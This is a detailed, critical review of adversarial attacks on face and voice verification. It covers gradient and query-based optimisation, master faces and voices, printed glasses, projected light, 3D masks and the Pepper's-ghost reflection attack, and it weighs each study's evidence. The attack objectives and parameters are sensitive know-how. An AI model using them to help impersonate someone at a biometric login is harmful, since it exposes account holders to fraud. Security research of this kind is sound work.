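Suppose a picture has 10,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Ben raises the inputs with positive weights by 0.02 and lowers the others by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Each change adds 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 to the score, and together they add 0.2. A picture that scored 0.65 now scores 0.85 and passes a threshold of 0.80.

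If Ben chose the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel out. The typical total would be √10,000 × 0.00002 = 0.002, a hundred times smaller. A matcher can therefore be very steady under random noise and still be easy to attack, so testing it with grainy pictures would not reveal the weakness.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A shift of a quarter of the full brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. The paper also gives an example in which a shift of about one brightness level changed the label that a large network gave a photograph.

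One explanation for why neural networks are vulnerable is that they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the "generally accepted" explanation and offered a rival one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, and the explanation predicts that a normal input and its adversarial version will lie on the same piece. In the tests they lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

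So the arithmetic above explains well why small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully describe real networks. Attackers don't need a full description, because they can take many short steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This works even if the model is only roughly linear over the length of a step.

### Light, paper and rooms

The calculation so far assumes that the matcher receives exactly the numbers Ben chose, as it does in an injection attack. In a presentation attack, printing, lighting, head movements and camera noise all change those numbers.

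Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the disturbances in the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation, "expectation" being the mathematical word for an average. For a matcher, the objective becomes:

maximise over δ: the average, over many transformations t, of s(t(x + δ), Anna)

Each t is one way the picture might reach the model, for instance slightly rotated, darker and noisier. At every step, the computer draws a new random set of transformations and follows the gradient averaged over them. Suppose one pattern raises the score by 0.30 from straight ahead but lowers it by 0.05 from the side, while another raises it by 0.15 from both. Optimising for the front view alone would select the first pattern, but the new objective selects the second because its average gain is 0.15 rather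 than 0.125.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method, with white-box access, on a network that sorts pictures into everyday categories such as "turtle" and "rifle". They altered 1,000 pictures to make the network put each one in a randomly chosen wrong category, and tested each under 1,000 simulated distortions. On average, the network put the pictures in the chosen category 96.4% of the time. When they altered the surfaces of simulated three-dimensional objects and showed them from many angles, the average was 83.4%.

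They also printed two of the objects, after adding colour-printing errors to the simulation. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59. These results showed that adversarial examples can work as physical objects. They are weaker evidence about logins, because the network was not a matcher and only two objects were printed.

Making a pattern robust to a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the input, so a pattern that works from every angle is generally easier to see.

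Sound undergoes similar changes between the attacker's loudspeaker and the victim's phone. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, simulated them as a chain, where ∗ again stands for convolution:

received sound = (((original ∗ loudspeaker) + noise) ∗ room) ∗ microphone

The recordings were optimised to match as many enrolled women as possible rather than a single victim. The playback simulation drew at random from measurements of four loudspeakers, nine rooms and seven microphones. Recordings optimised without the simulation matched 89.6% of the women when fed in directly, but only 9.3% after simulated playback. Recordings optimised with it matched 36.1% directly and 39.2% after simulated playback.

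The drop from 89.6% to 9.3% shows that results from digital files can greatly overstate how well a presentation attack works. Averaging recovered much, but not all, of the loss. All playback was simulated, and Marras and colleagues name the lack of a test through real air as one of the main limits of their work. Kamel and colleagues conclude from their survey that small adversarial changes to sound often fail over the air, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

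### Attacks from outside the model

An outsider can't calculate the gradient of a bank's matcher. One way around this is transfer, in which the attacker optimises the input against a substitute model on his own computer and hopes that it also fools the target. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs and training data often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example. They thought this happens because such networks learn similar weights, so a direction that misleads one tends to mislead another.

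An input optimised against one matcher may gain little against others. When Marras and colleagues optimised the waveform of a recording against the voice matcher VGGVox, the recording matched 89.6% of women on VGGVox but only 2.7% to 5.5% on three other matchers. Unaltered recordings matched almost as many on those three, at 2.5% to 4.6%.

They then stopped adding noise and adjusted the 256 numbers that control the speaker's voice in a voice-cloning system. On VGGVox, the new voices matched fewer women than the noise had (27.4%), but on the other three matchers they matched 10.8% to 16.8%, up from 4.3% to 9.6% for the starting voices. For men the gains were smaller, and on one matcher the rate fell. The two attacks probably differed because the noise exploited peculiarities of one network, while the new voices had features that several networks respond to. If so, an attack that looks or sounds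 like a plausible person is more dangerous to an unknown system than one that relies on a fine pattern.

The alternative to transfer is to use scores returned by the target itself. Ben can try a small change, then its opposite, and see which scores higher. For a direction u and a small step h, the slope is approximately:

[s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)] / 2h

Measuring each slope takes two queries, and the number of directions depends on how many numbers describe the input. Three seconds of sound at 16,000 values per second contain 48,000 numbers, so measuring the slope for each one separately would take 96,000 queries for a single step of the search.

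Trying random directions takes fewer queries but reveals less of the gradient. For an input of n numbers, k random directions capture on average k/n of the gradient's squared length. Fifty directions capture about 0.1% of it for a raw recording of 48,000 numbers, and about 20% for the 256 numbers that control a cloned voice. Attackers therefore prefer to search a generator's settings rather than individual pixels or audio samples.

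Hwang and colleagues' search through the settings of a speech generator needed about 500 queries, while FakeBob, an earlier attack on raw audio, needed at least 10,000 in their comparison. They also show that a small search space is not enough, because the scores guide the search poorly unless nearby settings produce nearby embeddings. With one widely used speech generator, the search improved quickly at first and then stalled. The space may also be too small to contain any voice close enough to the victim's, in which case the attack will fail however many queries it makes.

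A gradient estimated from a limited number of queries also works less well than the real gradient. Marras and colleagues used 100 samples for each estimate. Using estimates reduced the share of women matched on VGGVox from 85% to 59% at a similar level of distortion, and each pass through the data took about ten minutes instead of ten seconds.

Many logins return only "accepted" or "rejected". If Ben starts well below the threshold, every small change produces another rejection, so he can't tell which changes raise his score. Hwang and colleagues argue that scores are available more often than users might think, because some services send them to the phone without displaying them. Even with scores, a search that needs hundreds of queries would run into the limits on attempts.

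### Passing the matcher and the spoof detector together

A sample optimised only for the matcher may look very odd to a spoof detector. The reverse also happens: in ASVspoof 5, the Malafide filter made fakes harder to detect but less like the victim. An attacker who wants to get through the whole system has to combine the two aims. One way to write the joint objective is:

maximise over δ: the average over t of min(s − τ, d − κ)

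Here s is the matcher's score for the transformed sample and τ is its threshold, while d is the spoof detector's score for "live" and κ is its threshold. The objective is the smaller of the two margins, so the search always targets the check that is closer to failing. A weighted sum, a × s + b × d, is simpler to optimise, but a very high match score can then offset a failing score from the spoof detector.

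Sharif and colleagues showed that such combinations are practical. They trained a network to design eyeglass frames that misled a face recogniser and that a second network could not distinguish from real frames. The second network checked the design of the glasses, not whether a live person was wearing them, but a spoof detector could replace it in the formula. Kamel and colleagues treat attacks on voice spoof detectors as a separate class and report that some also target the matcher.

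A joint objective does not always have a solution. For example, the detector may measure depth with a separate sensor, and changing the ink on a flat sheet of paper does not make the sheet less flat. The attacker would have to optimise something else, such as the shape of a mask.

If the matcher accepts 90% of an attacker's samples, the spoof detector passes 20%, and the two results are independent, then 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of samples pass both. With five independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%.

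Both calculations assume independence. If 90% of samples match and 20% pass the spoof detector, the share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. It would be 10% if every sample the matcher rejected passed the spoof detector, and 20% if every sample that passed the spoof detector also matched.

The 63% is much less certain, because the same attacker usually shows much the same sample to the same system. In the extreme case, 18% of attackers have a sample that always works and the rest have one that never does, so the chance of success is 18% whether an attacker tries once or five times. If half the attackers have a 36% chance on each try and the others have none, the average chance of success is still 18% for one try, but about 45% for five.

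Adversarial examples seem to vary in how often they succeed. Athalye and colleagues tested 200 simulated objects and found an average success rate of 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Some objects did far worse than the average. Converting a published success rate for single tries into a rate for five tries therefore requires knowing how the failures are distributed.

An attacker can also succeed more often than with independent tries by choosing samples that each work where the others fail. If their successes never overlapped, five samples at 18% each would succeed 90% of the time.

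### One sample that matches many people

This idea of complementary samples is central to attacks that need no information about the victim. Researchers have long known that false matches are unevenly distributed. They call people who are easily mistaken for others "wolves" and people whom others easily match "lambs". The false match rate (FMR) is an average, so it does not show how well the most successful wolf would do. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) measures this with the wolf attack probability, the highest chance of success that any single sample can achieve.

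A master face is an artificial wolf. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, introduced the term and made such faces with a publicly available face generator. The objective replaces similarity to one victim with a count:

maximise over x: the share of enrolled people u for whom s(x, u) > τ

A master face would match far more people than an ordinary face does, so an attacker could try a few master faces on a stolen phone without knowing who owns it.

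Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, searched the settings of a face generator with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them. After finding a good face, they removed everyone it matched from the collection and searched for another to match people who remained. They made nine faces for each of six matchers. The table gives the share of people each set of nine matched, first in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection with 5,749 people, and then among 1,559 people from a more ethnically diverse collection (RFW), whose pictures they had not used in the search.

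| Matcher | LFW | RFW, unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 63.9% | 84.8% |
| FaceNet | 43.8% | 70.0% |
| SphereFace | 44.2% | 70.0% |
| MagFace | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Marras and colleagues made the same claim for voices. They optimised recordings against 1,000 speakers and tested them on 1,000 others. At a false alarm rate of 1% on VGGVox, a master voice matched an average of 69% of women and 38% of men, up from 2.4% and 0.4% for the original recordings. They could not explain why women were more vulnerable. Sets of five recordings chosen to complement one another generally did better than five chosen for their individual success.

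### Weak matchers and loose thresholds

The highest of these figures come from matchers that make many mistakes anyway. The last three matchers in the table are newer, and their coverage is much lower, though still well above chance on LFW. At their FMR of about 0.1% on that dataset, nine unrelated strangers would match about 0.9% of people, compared with 6.4% to 8.6% for the master faces.

The results depend as much on the thresholds as on the matchers. In the RFW test, the researchers set each threshold at the equal error rate, which was about 4% for the three older matchers. At that setting, nine strangers' faces would already match about 31% of people between them, if their results were independent. The master voices were tested at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, a hundred times the one in 10,000 that NIST's rules require. The voice matchers were also less accurate than the best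 of their time, partly because the researchers had kept 2,000 speakers out of the training data for their experiment.

In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested master faces published by other teams on six newer matchers. At an FMR of 0.1%, each face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people in the test collections, about what one would expect from an ordinary stranger's face. These results are consistent with the 6.4% to 8.6% for newer matchers, because those faces had been optimised against the matcher under test. Together, the results suggest that a master face is useful only to someone who can optimise it for the matcher under attack.

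Terhörst and colleagues also argue from geometry that the attack should become harder as matchers improve. Suppose a perfect matcher spaces people's embeddings so far apart that no two people match. A master face can then match only the people whose embeddings surround it. The number of people who fit into the whole space grows exponentially with the length of the embedding. By their formula, at the setting for an FMR of 0.1%, each value added to the embedding multiplies that number by about 1.6. The number who fit around one point grows only with about the cube of the length, so at lengths of 128 or 512, one face could cover only a negligible share of people.

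The argument is sound for a matcher that spaces people perfectly, but no real matcher does. The researchers solved the problem only for embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated the rest, and they recommend using the formula only for orders of magnitude. They also observe that published master faces mostly look very old or very young, which suggests that matchers place some groups of people close together, and a master face depends on such crowding.

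*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) revived the attack by addressing its need for the right matcher. Many services rent their matcher from a large provider, often openly, and anybody can rent the same one. An attacker can then compare pictures of his choice and receive scores without accessing the target service or knowing anything about the victim.

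With enough of these scores, an attacker can work out how the matcher arranges faces relative to one another. The attacker doesn't learn the actual embeddings, only the same arrangement turned by an unknown rotation. That is sufficient, because rotation doesn't change the distances between faces. The researchers selected the points that covered the most faces and then reconstructed a picture for each. Friedlander and colleagues had failed at this last step. They found nine points that covered 91.6% of people on Dlib, but the best picture they made from those points matched only about 2%.

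With 5 to 30 tries, Paik and Hwang succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as strangers would at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at one in 100,000. They tested freely available matchers and a commercial one. The result shows that an uninformed attacker can do better than a stranger would by chance.

The absolute rates remain low. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of thirty strangers matches is about 0.3%, and even the largest multiple raises it to no more than about 2.5%. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the upper limit is about 0.3%. The researchers also model only a matcher, without a spoof detector. If a spoof detector passed 20% of the pictures, independently of whether they matched, the 2.5% would fall to about 0.5%. That is a small risk for the owner of one stolen phone, but an attacker who can try 1,000 accounts and doesn't care which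 one opens could expect to get into about five.

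## Laboratory attacks on face recognition

An optimised input works as a presentation attack only if it still fools the system after it is printed or projected and a camera captures it while the face moves. Since 2016, researchers have tried printed glasses, projected light, 3D-printed masks and reflections in a sheet of glass. Most report frequent impersonation, but they define success so differently that their percentages are hard to compare.

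### Printed eyeglass frames

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned frames on paper, attached them to real glasses and wore them in front of a camera (*Accessorize to a Crime*). They had white-box access to the face recognition models.

"Accessorize to a Crime" first tested changes to the whole face in a digital image. Every impersonation succeeded, and the average pixel changed by only 1.7 brightness levels. But printing and scanning a pattern shifted the average pixel by 22.9 levels, which would have destroyed such a faint change. The paper therefore restricted the changes to the glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and let them be large and visible.

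They also added two terms to the objective:

minimise over r: [sum over the attacker's photos x of loss(x + r, target)] + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r)

Here r is the pattern on the frames, and the loss is low when the model identifies the wearer as the target. Summing over many photos favours a pattern that still works when the wearer moves slightly. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two new terms.

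Total variation (TV) measures how abruptly the colours change between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, it takes the differences from the neighbour on one side and the neighbour below, squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore contribute √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Cameras tend to blur sharp jumps between pixels, so they reproduce a smooth pattern more accurately.

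The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances from the pixel's colour to every printable colour, so one close match brings the product near zero. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel at 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0 × 0.3 = 0, while a white pixel at 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08.

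Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Each model was trained to recognise either 10 or 143 people, including the wearers, and picked the most likely person from that group. The researchers chose the targets at random. They then recounted the results, accepting an identification only if the model's confidence reached a threshold.

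| Wearer and target | People known to the model | Photos identified as the target | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B as wearer C | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| A as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| C as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The average is 68% without a threshold and 54% with one. The second figure is closer to what would happen at a login, which has to reject uncertain matches. But the larger model's threshold still let through 0.4% of ordinary strangers, 40 times the one in 10,000 that NIST's rules allow. Letting none through would have meant rejecting 59% of genuine photos.

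These results showed that a pattern worn by a live person can make a model identify the wearer as someone the attacker has chosen. They are weaker evidence about attacks on phones or banks, because the models matched each face to a short list of people and the attackers had full knowledge of the models.

### Generated frames and what people thought of them

The 2016 glasses had a blotchy pattern that might attract attention, so Sharif and colleagues used the frame-designing network from their 2019 paper. They included different head positions in training and, in a second experiment, different light levels. The same three people then wore the glasses while turning their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle.

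With the new glasses, the recogniser identified an average of 68% of video frames as the target across twelve combinations of wearer and model. The 2016 method averaged 31% on the same combinations. It had reached 68% in its own experiment, where the wearers moved less and the models were different. The new glasses averaged 61% when the lighting varied but the wearers kept their heads still.

The 68% leaves out some failures. When a pair of glasses did not work for a target, the researchers randomly picked another target, and they went through 22 to get twelve results. If the ten abandoned targets counted as zero, the average would be 37%. The 68% also includes frames that did not pass the threshold. Only 37% of frames in the twelve reported cases passed it, or about 20% if the abandoned targets counted as zero. The lower figures better describe the chances of an attacker who needs to open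 one particular account, because he cannot switch to an easier victim.

The researchers tested whether onlookers would notice the glasses by showing 301 people flat pictures of frames on a screen and asking which designs were real. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generated designs made for physical use and 34% of the older ones. The best 14% of the generated designs for physical use were judged real as often as the more convincing half of the real designs. These percentages apply only to the pictures, since nobody in the study saw a person wearing the glasses.

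### Light projected onto the face

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) tried to impersonate people by projecting coloured light onto the attacker's face. They chose a projector because it lets an attacker switch victims immediately, whereas glasses have to be printed again for each victim.

Light from a projector adds to the colours already on the skin, and the camera then changes the mixture. The researchers measured these colour changes and corrected the pattern for them in advance. They also needed a pattern that worked when the attacker moved, but averaging the gradient over many simulated movements was too slow for a live attack. They averaged the pictures instead:

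average picture = w₀x + w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + …

Each T is a change to the attacker's picture x, such as a shift or rotation, and the weights w add up to 1. The computer then optimised the pattern for the average picture and the original together. This is much faster than averaging the scores but less exact, because a pattern that works on a blend of several pictures may not work on each of them.

The experiment had 50 live participants, 25 of whom tried to impersonate the comedian Rowan Atkinson in the main test. The researchers used one photo of him to compute the pattern and a different one as the enrolled picture, as a real attacker would probably have to. They set the threshold at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

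| System | Access | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (open-source) | White-box | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| SphereFace (open-source) | White-box | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Commercial system | Black-box, pattern computed on FaceNet | 15 of 25 (60%) |

Changing the target made little difference to the success rate. When 15 people each impersonated one of three other celebrities, they succeeded in 14 attempts on FaceNet and 12 on SphereFace. Another ten people each impersonated the five people in a photo collection who most resembled them, and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts on FaceNet and 39 of 50 on SphereFace.

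This is better evidence than the glasses results in that many more people took part and the threshold was strict. However, the rule for success was generous, because an attempt succeeded if any one picture from about 30 seconds of recording passed the threshold. The sample for the commercial system was also small, with 15 successes in 25 attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 79%.

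None of the tested systems had a spoof detector. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that detectors designed for printed photos and masks would miss projected light, but left testing this for later. They also assumed that the attacker knows the lighting at the site and can adjust the projector to it. Strong room light could overpower the pattern, and a pattern that covered most of the face could prevent the software from finding a face.

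### Glasses for infrared cameras

Some face logins use near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. The camera supplies its own lighting, so the picture barely changes with the light in the room. The picture also records brightness but no colour, which leaves an attacker fewer values to manipulate. Researchers had therefore thought that infrared systems might be harder to fool.

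*Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this idea with glasses printed in shades of grey. The researchers had white-box access to six models, each of which compared an infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photos and picked the most similar person. Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and the researchers took ten pictures for each combination of wearer and model.

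| Model | Pictures identified as the target |
|---|---|
| LightCNN | 100% |
| LightCNN-DVG, whole gallery | 96.66% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people | 66.66% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people | 76.66% |
| LightCNN-Rob, trained to resist such attacks | 36.66% |
| ResNeSt | 90.00% |

The average of 78% is good evidence that infrared recognition alone does not stop a well-informed attacker. But the models did not apply a threshold, so the target only had to be the best match in the gallery, even if the match was poor. A login system with a threshold might have rejected some of these pictures.

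Each row has only three wearers, so the differences between the models are less reliable than they look. The model with 100 people scored lower than the one with the whole gallery because one wearer failed in all ten pictures, while the other two succeeded in all of theirs. When Cohen and Sharif tested many more people by giving the models the altered pictures as files, the smaller galleries were slightly easier to attack.

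### Printed masks and masks of light

A camera that measures depth may reveal that glasses or stickers are flat. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes AT3D, a method that uses a 3D-printed piece with realistic relief to cover part of the attacker's face. In the paper's depth and infrared images, flat patches stood out, while the printed piece looked much like part of a face.

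A detailed 3D face consists of thousands of points, and optimising each one tends to exploit peculiarities of a single matcher. The researchers instead used a standard statistical model of faces, which builds any face from an average:

shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β

colour = average colour + B₃τ

The B terms describe typical ways faces vary, for example in width. α, β and τ are lists of 80, 64 and 80 numbers that set how strongly each variation appears. The search therefore adjusts only 224 numbers, and every result still looks like a face. Similarly, restricting a search to a generator's settings helped cloned voices fool unfamiliar matchers.

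The search starts from the victim's own numbers and keeps the attacker's pose, so the printed piece is partly a mask of the victim from the beginning. An ordinary mask of the same region, made without the optimisation, might therefore achieve some of the same success.

Yang and colleagues optimised the pieces on a substitute matcher and tested them on commercial products: three recognition services, four spoof-detection services, two phones and two access-control systems with several sensors. They report that the pieces unlocked phones and passed the access-control systems. This is stronger evidence than a high success rate on an open-source matcher, because a phone uses its own threshold and runs its matcher and spoof detector together.

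The AT3D paper compares its tests with those of seven earlier physical attacks. None of the seven had been tested against both a commercial matcher and a commercial spoof defence, and each had 3 to 30 physical tests, compared with 50 for AT3D.

A printed piece fits one attacker and imitates one victim. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead projected a computed 3D pattern of light onto the face. Their simulation includes how skin reflects and scatters light and how the camera processes the image. They argue that earlier physical attacks often fail liveness checks because a mask covers the skin, while projected light leaves it uncovered, and they report that their method worked both digitally and on real faces. Reviewing such work in *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) note that both methods are limited in practice because AT3D needs specialised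 printing and an exact fit, and ProjAttacker needs a projector and controlled lighting.

### The Ghost Attack

The Ghost Attack requires neither optimisation nor knowledge of the matcher. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that the audience sees a transparent figure on stage. Here the glass stands between the attacker and the camera and reflects a picture of the victim, so the camera records both faces at once:

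camera picture = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's picture

R, the share of light that the glass reflects, was small, so the researchers made the victim's picture brighter than the other face. By this formula, the two faces were about equally bright in the camera image at the strongest setting. The result resembles a morph, except that the faces blend in the light before it reaches the camera.

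Fitzsimmons and Czajka used existing pictures of 100 people and recorded one video for each as the overlay went from absent to full strength. They sampled 8,482 frames and ran them through five open-source matchers. They report the results as IAPAR, although they calculated them for each matcher without a spoof detector. For each threshold, the first percentage is the share of frames accepted as anyone other than the person in the original picture, the second is the share of frames accepted as the victim, and the third is the share of videos in which at least one frame was accepted as someone else.

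| Matcher | FMR 5%: someone else | FMR 5%: victim | FMR 5%: videos | FMR 1%: someone else | FMR 1%: victim | FMR 1%: videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 9% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 2% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 27% | 5.52% | 5.52% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 27% | 7.26% | 7.26% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 93% | 2.84% | 2.84% | 19% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 99% | 13.67% | 0.00% | 81% |

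The paper's main figure is 32.75%, for ArcFace, but most of the frames counted in that figure matched a third person who was neither the face on display nor the victim. At the stricter threshold, ArcFace accepted no frames as the victim, so a one-to-one login for the victim's account would have rejected all of them.

Third-person matches matter for a door that searches a whole database rather than checking a claimed identity, but many of them may be due to chance. At an FMR of 5%, an ordinary stranger compared with 98 other people in the database would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Fitzsimmons and Czajka found that digital morphs matched third people less often than the ghosts did on ArcFace and VGG-Face, but they did not report how often the unaltered pictures matched third people.

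The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l are more worrying, because every accepted frame matched the victim. The overlay succeeded at some point in 27 of 100 videos on buffalo_l, the newest matcher in the test, even at the stricter threshold. The share of frames understates the danger, because it includes frames with a weak overlay or none, and an attacker would choose the strength that worked best. MagFace resisted the attack well but rejected 14.81% of genuine pictures.

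The researchers also report an "evasion success rate" of up to 44.66%, which measures how often the overlay stopped the original person from being the closest match, regardless of the threshold. The highest rate was for MagFace, which accepted almost no frames as showing someone else, so it describes concealment rather than impersonation.

### Spoof and morph detectors in the Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack defeats the matcher, the spoof detector and the morph detector at the same time. For the spoof detectors, they used a subset of the same frames and set the thresholds to reject 1% of genuine samples.

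| Spoof detector | Passed without a ghost | Passed at full strength (APCER) | Average APCER at 70–100% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 94.50% | 96.27% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.50% | 79.80% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 89.25% | 87.60% |

The APCER of 80% to 96% has little to do with the ghost, as the first column shows. The researchers filmed the original faces on a laptop screen instead of filming live people, so even the frames "without a ghost" were screen replays, one of the oldest kinds of spoof. A working detector should have rejected them. All three detectors accepted at least 89% of these frames, although the researchers had trained two of them on collections that include screen replays. Adding the ghost made DeepPixBiS and DeepFace reject more frames and barely affected MobileNetV2.

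Fitzsimmons and Czajka used faces on screens so that others could repeat the test. They argue that live people would not have changed their conclusions, because the matchers recognised the filmed faces and the detectors rejected few of them. The first reason is reasonable support for the matcher results, but the second is circular, because a low rejection rate for faces on a screen shows only that the detectors missed the screen. The experiment therefore does not show whether a ghost over a live face would pass a spoof detector that works. A live face would also move, so the reflection could become misaligned.

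Researchers tested four morph detectors on 8,482 frames and, for comparison, on ordinary digital morphs. They set the thresholds so that the detectors rejected 3% of genuine pictures.

| Morph detector | Ghost frames missed | Digital morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.96% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXT | 20.44% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet | 50.50% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.20% | 100% |

ViT-B/16 missed the most ghost frames, but it also missed every digital morph, so it was a poor detector to begin with. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from ConvNeXT and EfficientNet, which caught every digital morph. ConvNeXT still missed a fifth of the ghost frames, and EfficientNet missed half. Some ghost frames had a very faint overlay or none, which makes the misses look worse than they were. Morph detectors also matter mainly at enrolment, and many login systems would not run one.

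The researchers did not report how many frames passed all three checks, and the separate rates are not enough to calculate it. On buffalo_l, 7.26% of frames matched the victim at the stricter threshold. DeepPixBiS rejected about 20% of strong ghost frames, and the rejected frames could include all the matching frames or none.

The thresholds are another reason for caution, because an FMR of 1% is 100 times the limit in NIST's rules and 5% is 500 times. The researchers calculated the thresholds from different photo collections, so the FMRs for the 100 test people may have been higher or lower. The researchers acknowledge that a much stricter threshold might require a stronger reflection than their equipment could produce.

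The experiment did not include a structured-light sensor, which projects a known pattern of light and calculates depth from the way a face distorts it. DeepPixBiS only estimates depth from an ordinary picture. A real depth sensor would easily detect that the laptop screen used in the experiment was flat. If a live attacker were behind the glass, the sensor would probably detect a real face and pass it, but a matcher that compared face shapes should then reject him because the shape would be his own.

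Depth sensing also has weaknesses. Li et al. (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, used light to add false points to the measured shape of a face. They report a high success rate against two kinds of 3D matcher, even when the person's head moved. However, unlike a reflected photo, their attack was optimised for 3D recognition.

### How the test design changes the success rate

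The table sets the main impersonation experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Access to the model | Threshold | People | Physical or digital | Spoof detector | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016, glasses | White-box | None, then moderate | 3 wearers, 6 pairs | Physical | None | 68%, then 54% |
| The same team, 2016, online service Face++ | Black-box, with scores | None | 4 pairs | Digital | None | 100% |
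| Sharif and colleagues, 2019, generated glasses | White-box | None, then moderate | 3 wearers, 12 reported pairs | Physical | None | 68%, then 37% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, open-source systems | White-box | FMR 0.01% | 25 | Physical | None | 92% and 84% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, commercial system | Black-box, by transfer | FMR 0.01% | 25 | Physical | None | 60% |
| Cohen and Sharif, infrared glasses | White-box | None | 3 wearers, 18 pairs | Physical | None | 78% |
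| Cohen and Sharif, same glasses on other models | Black-box, by transfer | None | 3 wearers | Physical | None | 0% to 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, phones and access control | Black-box, by transfer | The products' own | 50 physical tests | Physical | Yes, commercial | Unlocked phones and passed access control |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka, accepted as the victim | Black-box, no queries | FMR 5%, then 1% | 100 faces on a screen | Physical | Tested separately | 0.5% to 9%, then 0% to 7% |

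Comparing rows from different studies is risky because several conditions change at once. Changes within a study are more informative.

In both studies that tested it, attacks succeeded less often without access to the target model. The success rate for projected light fell from 92% on FaceNet to 60% on the commercial system. Attacks using the infrared glasses succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time when transferred between versions of LightCNN, and never when transferred to or from ResNeSt, a different type of network. A similar design evidently helps, so an attacker who has to guess how a product works can't count on a success rate measured between similar models.

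An attacker who cannot see inside a face recognition model can sometimes fool it by using the scores it returns. Sharif and colleagues tested Face++, a commercial recognition service, and used only its answers to find a pattern for glasses that would impersonate someone else. All four impersonations succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries. But the researchers had set up the service to choose among ten people, and they submitted image files instead of wearing the glasses.

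Attacks also succeed much more often when designs are added to image files than when people wear them. When Sharif and colleagues added their 2019 designs to photos digitally, an average of 94.5% of impersonations succeeded at a strict threshold. When people wore the designs, 37% of frames passed thresholds that were no stricter. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is not purely due to printing and cameras, because the digital test involved more people and random targets.

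Projected-light attacks may lose less of their effect when they move from digital tests to physical ones. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) reports that similarity scores fell by an average of 14% between digital and physical attacks. A drop of that size can still change the outcome. For example, a score of 0.89 would fall to about 0.77, below a threshold of 0.80. Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted patterns on faces to prevent recognition and compared simulated results with results from 1,120 photos of 20 people. The simulation overestimated the effect but usually ranked the patterns and models in the right order.

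The reported success rate depends as much on the counting rule as on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues counted a person as successful if any picture in 30 seconds passed, while the studies of glasses measured the share of pictures that passed. Several of the experiments can be scored both ways from the published results.

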